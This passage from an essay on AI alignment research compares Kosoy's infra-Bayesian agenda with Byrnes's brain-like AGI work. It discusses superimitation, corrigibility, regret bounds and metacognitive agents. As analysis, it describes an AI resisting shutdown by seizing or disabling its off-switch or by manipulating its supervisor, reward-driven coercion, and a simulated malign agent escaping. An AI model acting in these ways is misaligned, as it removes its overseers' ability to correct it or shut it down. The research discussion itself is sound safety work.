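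Kosoy argues that an AI tied to the beliefs of a less informed user can still reach better conclusions than the user, because it can start from those beliefs and then learn from much more evidence.

Her candidate protocol is Physicalist Superimitation. A superimitator takes another agent's way of behaving, works out what that agent is after, and pursues the same goals much more effectively. In its simplest form, the protocol considers each hypothesis about the universe and does the following:

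1. It identifies all the agents in that universe.
2. It picks out the user, for example as the agent who sees all of the AI's outputs and many of whose actions the AI can see. It discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or several.
3. It infers the user's utility function from how the user behaved, or would have behaved, before the AI began to influence them. The AI therefore gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

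The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the user's inferred values in each. These steps specify what the AI should maximize, but Kosoy does not yet have a practical algorithm for doing it.

The word "physicalist" refers to the protocol's defence against an attack described by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A learner might come to believe it lives in a simulation whose creators control what it will see next, and act to suit them. An ordinary Bayesian agent is prone to this because its hypotheses describe the world from its own point of view, as a rule connecting its actions to its observations. A very influential AI would then give far more weight than its user to the idea that someone is simulating its experience in particular. Its beliefs would diverge from the user's even if their priors looked the same.

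In infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses instead describe the universe and the computations it is running. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start from similar priors and share most of their evidence. She reasons that anyone who simulates the AI's experience must also simulate the user the AI is watching, so the AI and the user should take the possibility that they are being simulated about equally seriously.

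Kosoy has not proved this, and it is unclear whether humans count as physicalist agents. A crude copy of the user might also be enough for the simulators. Physicalism also restricted which values an agent could have, so the AI might ignore a user's wish for certain computations not to happen. Kosoy later called this restriction by far the biggest issue with the framework and reported a proposed solution.

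Kosoy writes that thinking about Christiano's attack led her to formulate one of the five key problems of her agenda, "Cartesian privilege", which is the assumption that the agent occupies a special place in the universe. She adds that one can justify the problem without mentioning alignment. As Byrnes would expect, thinking about a specific and rather strange failure revealed a missing part of the theory, and a proof of epistemic alignment would have to use the repair. But the repair changes what a hypothesis is in general and adds no special rule about simulators, which fits Kosoy's view that a good theory can cover failures nobody lists. The episode gives little support to a programme that ignores strange failures while choosing its models, but Kosoy had already told Byrnes that her programme doesn't ignore them.

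In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy thinks that aligning a full superintelligence using Physicalist Superimitation, or something like it, is easier than aligning an AI restricted to narrow domains. As evidence that such an AI was aligned, she would want a lot of detailed mathematics, with computational experiments and knowledge from other sciences to support its assumptions.

### Shaping the goals directly

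In the brain-like AGI that Byrnes pictures, some items in the learned world-model end up flagged as good or bad, and the AI plans towards the good ones. For him, alignment means that the flags match what people want the AI to be trying to do. The flags exist before any output does, so this match isn't a measure of performance. In 2021 he guessed that the best approach would go straight from human intentions to the flags, perhaps by finding the concept of human values inside the world-model and marking it as good. He thought that with such techniques, a carefully designed outer objective might not help very much.

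He has since become more pessimistic about this. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he distinguishes the learning process that updates the AGI's picture of the world from the one that uses reward to update its desires. If the second process runs freely, the desires fit the reward function too well, including its mistakes, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting. For example, an AGI that gets reward from human approval might kidnap people's families to force them to approve.

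Developers could stop or limit the updates once the desires look good, but then the AGI's final desires would depend on what it happened to learn first, and its concepts would keep changing as it discovered new things. People judge whether a strange future counts as "human flourishing" by consulting their own moral reactions. An AGI with a frozen desire for human flourishing lacks those reactions unless somebody builds them in, and it may extend the concept in ways that people would find obviously wrong. So the ontological crisis returns as the main danger of under-sculpting. Byrnes offers no plan for avoiding both dangers.

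In *My AGI safety research*, written that December, he places his two types of plan on this spectrum. One is to insert desires directly, and the other is to design a reward function inspired by human social instincts. He thinks both have severe problems ("I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks"). With the second, he worries most that human instincts may have good effects only in agents that run at human speed within a human society, where no one is too powerful. For 2026, he aimed to make progress on the alignment problem for brain-like AGI or towards a proof that it has no solution.

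### Whether corrigibility can be defined

The two have also both come to doubt corrigibility itself. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that it seems "a not especially natural concept", and is therefore hard to formalize and build. She had earlier pointed out that people want to be able to modify an AI because they may have made mistakes in creating it, but a mistake that ruins alignment might ruin corrigibility too. Corrigibility has a definite meaning only once the designers say which parts of the system they assume to be right. She thinks weak versions such as the Hippocratic principle may be feasible, but Physicalist Superimitation doesn't rely on corrigibility. An AI that met her 2023 criterion would leave its off-switch alone only when doing so served the user's values, according to the user's beliefs, so it is very important that the AI infer those values correctly.

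Byrnes's own doubt comes from psychology. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026), he notes that an AI could prevent its shutdown by disabling the button or by talking its supervisor out of pressing it. A definition of corrigibility must therefore exclude manipulation but allow honest advice, which is hard because even plain facts can change what a person wants. He argues that people draw this line by imagining free will as an uncaused cause, and feel that someone was manipulated when their action seems to come from another person's will. An AI that understood people very well would see causes behind all their desires, so the distinction would mean less and less to it. Byrnes guesses that neither corrigibility nor manipulation has a precise definition that would be useful for alignment.

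John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He expects a general intelligence to solve problems by splitting them into subproblems and giving each to a copy of the same problem-solving module. If the modules overwrote one another's goals whenever it helped with their own subproblem, the system could never carry out a complicated plan, so a working AGI must contain some form of corrigibility between its parts. Wentworth suspects there is one natural way to achieve this, but admits he can't tell from his argument what it is.

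Byrnes replied that human minds don't have modules in such a literal sense. Someone drying a sweater for a party keeps the party in mind, and learns from the mistake if the sweater shrinks. An AI would similarly keep its supervisor's wishes in mind, which he says many people already treat as the default plan for corrigibility. He doesn't know how to make a brain-like AGI do this reliably.

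## Third case: an AI that must invent new concepts

The HTDL assistant has to predict which of its user's ideas will work, and on a hard problem those ideas may be new. Byrnes thinks Kosoy's approach is most likely to fail here. Her guarantees start from a learner that already has a set of hypotheses, and he doubts that any simple and safe procedure can supply good enough hypotheses.

### Hypotheses that leave questions open

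Realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, fails partly because of the world's size. A model of 100 objects, each with ten possible states, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible states. A learner can use only hypotheses that it has enough computing power to work with, and the real world contains far more than it can compute.

Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a world that is an endless sequence of bits, and the hypothesis that all the odd bits are zero. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution, so it would also have to assign probabilities to the even bits. Kosoy's hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which the odd bits are zero with probability 1. In some of these distributions the even bits are fair coin flips, in some they are all ones, and in some they follow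 patterns that no computer could calculate. The set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

To choose between options, the agent values each one by its expected payoff under the least favourable distribution in the set. For a set Ψ and a payoff *f*, Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, write this as

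E_Ψ[*f*] = min E_μ[*f*], taken over all distributions μ in Ψ.

Suppose a ticket earns 1 point if the third bit is zero. Every distribution in the set makes that certain, so the ticket is worth 1. A similar ticket for the fourth bit is worth 0, because some distributions in the set make that bit a one. An agent offered a guaranteed 0.6 points for either ticket would keep the third-bit ticket and trade away the fourth-bit ticket.

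It would trade the fourth-bit ticket even for a guaranteed 0.1, whereas a Bayesian who treated the even bits as coin flips would value the ticket at 0.5. A second ticket, which pays if the fourth bit is *one*, is also worth 0 by itself, but the two together are worth 1 because one of them must pay. No single probability for the fourth bit could give all three values.

Learning makes the choices under this rule less cautious, because several hypotheses can be true at once. If the even bits are all zero and the learner's hypotheses include "every bit is zero", that hypothesis guarantees a full point from the fourth-bit ticket. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the payoff that a true hypothesis guarantees. An algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis therefore does about as well as the highest payoff guaranteed by any true hypothesis, and misses only the regularities that none of its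 hypotheses express. One of their examples is a household robot that can give definite odds for its own movements and for objects, but leaves open how people will behave, including how they will react to the robot.

### Prediction markets as a rival, then as a component

Byrnes had seen other ways to leave questions open. The law of conservation of energy does not predict the half-life of tritium, and nobody considers this a flaw. In a prediction market, a trader who knows Brazilian politics can bet on elections there and ignore everything else. Logical induction, a theory of belief developed by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, builds on this idea. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as market prices and requires, roughly, that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk.

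Byrnes preferred the market approach because he thought the neocortex builds its world-model in a similar way, which would make the approach almost certainly compatible with AGI. He worried that infra-Bayesianism might take too much computation to use. Kosoy replied that such a market only makes forecasts, and that it isn't clear how to apply it to an agent that has to act, while infra-Bayesianism was designed for such agents. She also saw no reason to think her theory was harder to compute, since it has efficient algorithms in some simple cases.

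The two ideas later turned out to fit together. In Appel and Kosoy's 2025 algorithm, a market makes the predictions and each bettor in it represents an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. A round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm sets odds on what will happen after each possible action. It chooses them so that the bettors' total wealth will stay the same whatever happens.
2. Each hypothesis bets against the odds if they fall outside its set of distributions. A separate, pessimistic bettor bets that rewards will be lower than the odds imply.
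3. The algorithm chooses an action, weighing the reward it expects now against information that would help it tell the hypotheses apart.
4. The outcome settles the bets, and wealth moves to the bettors who did well.

If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would profit steadily and end up with more than all the wealth in the market. That is impossible, so the odds must come to agree with the hypothesis. The prediction error is a squared distance between distributions, summed over rounds. With *N* hypotheses, the total error relative to a true one is at most ln(200*N*) with 99% probability, however many rounds there are. This bound is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million, so adding hypotheses reduces accuracy only slightly.

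Appel and Kosoy also apply the method to reinforcement learning in repeated episodes. Their bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound grew with its two-thirds power. Over a million episodes, ignoring all other factors, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve the same growth rate, so Byrnes's doubt about computation still partly applies. Each episode also starts afresh, so the result doesn't cover traps that last from one episode to the next.

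### Why inventing concepts might take a goal-seeking learner

Even with a better way to weigh hypotheses, an AI needs to have the hypotheses first. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes imagines a user writing a blog post about AI alignment who is about to type an original idea. He argues that the AI can foresee where the idea will lead better than the user can only if it has already had the idea itself and worked through its consequences.

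This seems right for an AI that has to choose between original ideas. An assistant without original ideas could still help in lesser ways, for example by noticing that the user's forecasts tend to improve after an hour on small test cases. It could also hand control back whenever it couldn't predict well, which would make it safe but not much use on the problems Kosoy most wants help with.

Byrnes next compares finding new concepts to winning a video game. A thinker can make various moves, such as looking for an analogy or asking whether a pattern generalizes, and each move affects what can come next. With ten possible moves at every step, there are 10²⁰ paths of twenty steps. Early hints may suggest that a path is promising, but the thinker usually finds out whether it was only in hindsight. Byrnes concludes that the only reliable method is to keep trying things and learn from experience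 which strategies work.

Byrnes calls this RL-on-thoughts, meaning reinforcement learning that rewards changes to the world-model itself. He says human brains do this. Someone lying motionless in bed can have pleasant and unpleasant thoughts, and can hit on an idea that changes what they believed.

The comparison works well against a learner that just adjusts the weights on a fixed list, because a concept missing from the list can never gain weight. The word "only" is harder to defend, because a learner might pick up good habits of thought by imitating records of how people solved problems, without getting any rewards itself. Byrnes also points to the two most intelligent kinds of algorithm he knew of in 2021, but just one is a clear case. He writes that brains definitely build their world-models in a goal-seeking way, and that deep neural networks might start to.

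An AI that learns this way would need more than rewards to reach a superhuman level. Byrnes imagines one helping someone invent microscopes. It notices that lenses may be related to symplectic transformations, a topic in advanced mathematics, and makes understanding them a temporary goal. It decides to reread a linear algebra textbook because it expects that to help. Over time it also learns which of its own thoughts tend to lead to understanding, an ability Byrnes calls metacognition. He thinks such an AI would, by default, work out that controlling its off-switch would help it keep learning, and then find a way to control it.

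The largest jump in the argument is from an AI managing its thoughts to an AI seizing a switch. A program that searches for proofs also sets itself subgoals, such as proving a lemma, without making plans about the computer it runs on. To seize the switch, an AI would have to know about it, be able to affect it, and want to keep learning for long enough that a shutdown would get in the way.

In HTDL, it would be hard to keep the knowledge from the AI, because it has to model its user in detail and the user in Byrnes's example is writing about AI safety. The AI would also have a means of influence, since its forecasts help decide what the assistant does. Its goals would depend on its training. Byrnes gives a reason for concern about those goals but doesn't show that training would normally lead to the dangerous outcome.

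Kosoy's delegation method doesn't remove the concern, because it restricts the AI to outputs that a human might produce but leaves it free to learn in its own way. Byrnes thinks researchers could instead build a world-model by imitating how humans come to understand things, but he considers that a very different programme, closer to his own.

Byrnes concludes that building a really good prior, with useful concepts that no human has thought of, is "almost as hard as the whole AGI safety problem". If so, researchers would run into wireheading, deception and ontological crises while building the prior, so they couldn't wait until they had it to worry about safety.

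### Kosoy's metacognitive agents

Kosoy agreed with Byrnes about RL-on-thoughts. She said she was trying to formalize it in a model she then called Turing RL, and that it didn't invalidate her whole approach. But she objected when he wrote that she had a particular class of algorithms in mind, something like Bayesian updating on a list. "I'm thinking about a particular class of desiderata," she answered. A learner that invents its own concepts can also satisfy a regret bound, and in her view any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm has vanishing average regret for some natural prior.

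That corrects Byrnes's account of her work, but it doesn't resolve his worry. Her claim partly defines "reasonable", and engineers could build a powerful learner that doesn't meet that definition. A learner can also have low average regret and still fail disastrously in some worlds. If it loses everything in worlds with a combined weight of 0.001 and nothing in the rest, its average regret is only 0.001.

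*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls Turing RL the theory of metacognitive agents. Kosoy dropped the old name because "reinforcement learning" suggests a world without traps. A metacognitive agent has the usual external interface for acting on the world and observing it, plus an internal interface where it can run any program and see the output. It forms beliefs about programs by learning, much as it does about the world.

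Chess shows why this could help. The rules are short, but a person who knows them perfectly still doesn't know the best move, because finding it takes an enormous computation. An agent could run many games internally, find patterns in the results and use them in a real match. Kosoy suggests that an agent could approach the whole external world in the same way. "The world behaves according to this program" can be a simple hypothesis even when nobody could work out everything the program implies. Much of the agent's ignorance about the world is then ignorance about the results of computations.

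The agent decides which programs to run, so it can learn which lines of inquiry are worth pursuing. Kosoy thinks it could also improve its own learning algorithm using what it learns. She contrasts this with logical induction, which learns from a fixed sequence of theorems and doesn't use its discoveries to get better at learning.

Byrnes and Kosoy may therefore disagree about priors partly because they use the word differently. Byrnes's "really good prior" includes the new concepts that the AI has found. A metacognitive agent could start with a much simpler prior and find its concepts by running programs. That starting prior would still need to favour simple hypotheses, be rich enough for the real world and allow efficient planning. Kosoy lists finding such a prior as one of her own open problems, and says that researchers may already have found one through deep learning without anyone understanding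 how.

Running programs could also help with traps. An agent can't safely discover by trial and error which real actions are irreversible, but it can experiment freely with programs if running them does no lasting damage. Kosoy treats this assumption as a reasonable approximation for most programs, though she acknowledges in a footnote that some code might exploit a hardware flaw.

For a metacognitive agent, running programs is a way of thinking, so Kosoy's approximation amounts to assuming that most thoughts are harmless. This conflicts with Byrnes's claim that the search for powerful new concepts is itself dangerous. Kosoy describes one way the search could be dangerous. An agent that is certain that computations have no side effects might simulate a malign agent, which then escapes.

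The assumption that most programs are harmless may be too weak. Suppose one program in 100 million does irreversible harm. An agent that runs a billion programs at random will run about ten harmful ones, and its chance of avoiding them all is about 0.005%. A real agent would look for useful programs rather than choose at random, and programs that contain capable planners may be among the most useful. Kosoy's suggestion of partly randomizing the code makes sense against an exploit that depends on exact details, but a malign planner might survive small changes to the code around it.

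The model also leaves out one of Byrnes's fears, that the learner choosing the programs will acquire the wrong goal. In Kosoy's example, the danger comes from a program that the agent runs. A strong enough regret bound would limit the harm from a wrong goal too, but someone would have to prove it for a learner that actually invents concepts.

### Results since 2021

In early 2023, a mathematician who had spent three months studying infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy's mentorship published a mostly critical assessment. He wrote that the theory had many definitions and some conjectures, but hardly any theorems showing that its agents had a good property that earlier idealized agents lacked. He also doubted that such theorems would matter much, because he expected the first dangerous AIs to be messy collections of heuristics, only loosely similar to any ideal agent. In his analogy, knowing the difference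 between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian decision-making would not have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements.

The regret bounds published since then partly answer the complaint about missing theorems. Kosoy analysed a simple class of infra-Bayesian decision problems in 2024, and the 2025 paper improved her bound so that regret grows linearly with the dimension of the hypothesis space instead of quadratically. These results don't show that real AIs will be close enough to the theory for the bounds to apply.

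Kosoy's work on metacognitive agents is less developed, so her answer to Byrnes's argument about RL-on-thoughts is still mostly a plan for a theory. She has sketched how an agent might cope with traps when the exact best plan is too hard to compute. The agent treats its own predictions as a program it can run, learns rough regularities in the output, and plans with those. She has also proposed a formal definition of an agent that learns to learn better. But in a later comment on her 2023 overview, she wrote that an in-depth analysis was still pending, and the two papers she announced in 2025 are about other parts of the agenda.

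### The argument and the AI systems of 2026

AI systems have since shown that they can produce original ideas in at least one difficult field, mathematics. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) discusses ten major problems that OpenAI had just solved with AI. One solution was the first construction of a non-sofic group, which Gowers understood to be one of the most important open problems in group theory. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced in November that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

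Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training models to reason. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that models trained on automatically checkable problems learn by themselves to break a problem into steps and to go back and forth between approaches. This resembles Byrnes's video game example and supports his view that trial, error and reward help a machine find new ideas.

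This training isn't quite what Byrnes meant by RL-on-thoughts, though, because it rewards correct answers rather than improvements to the world-model. The written reasoning also may not show the thoughts that led to the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of readable steps.

Byrnes still expects brain-like AGI to be a qualitatively different next generation of AI, and a recent interview with him described the reinforcement learning in current models as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, or planning towards outcomes. On that view, the good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence of how safe full RL-on-thoughts would be. But he allowed in his 2021 post that RL-on-thoughts could appear inside a black box trained by gradient descent, without anybody programming it. Researchers would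 have to look inside the models to find out how far that has already happened.
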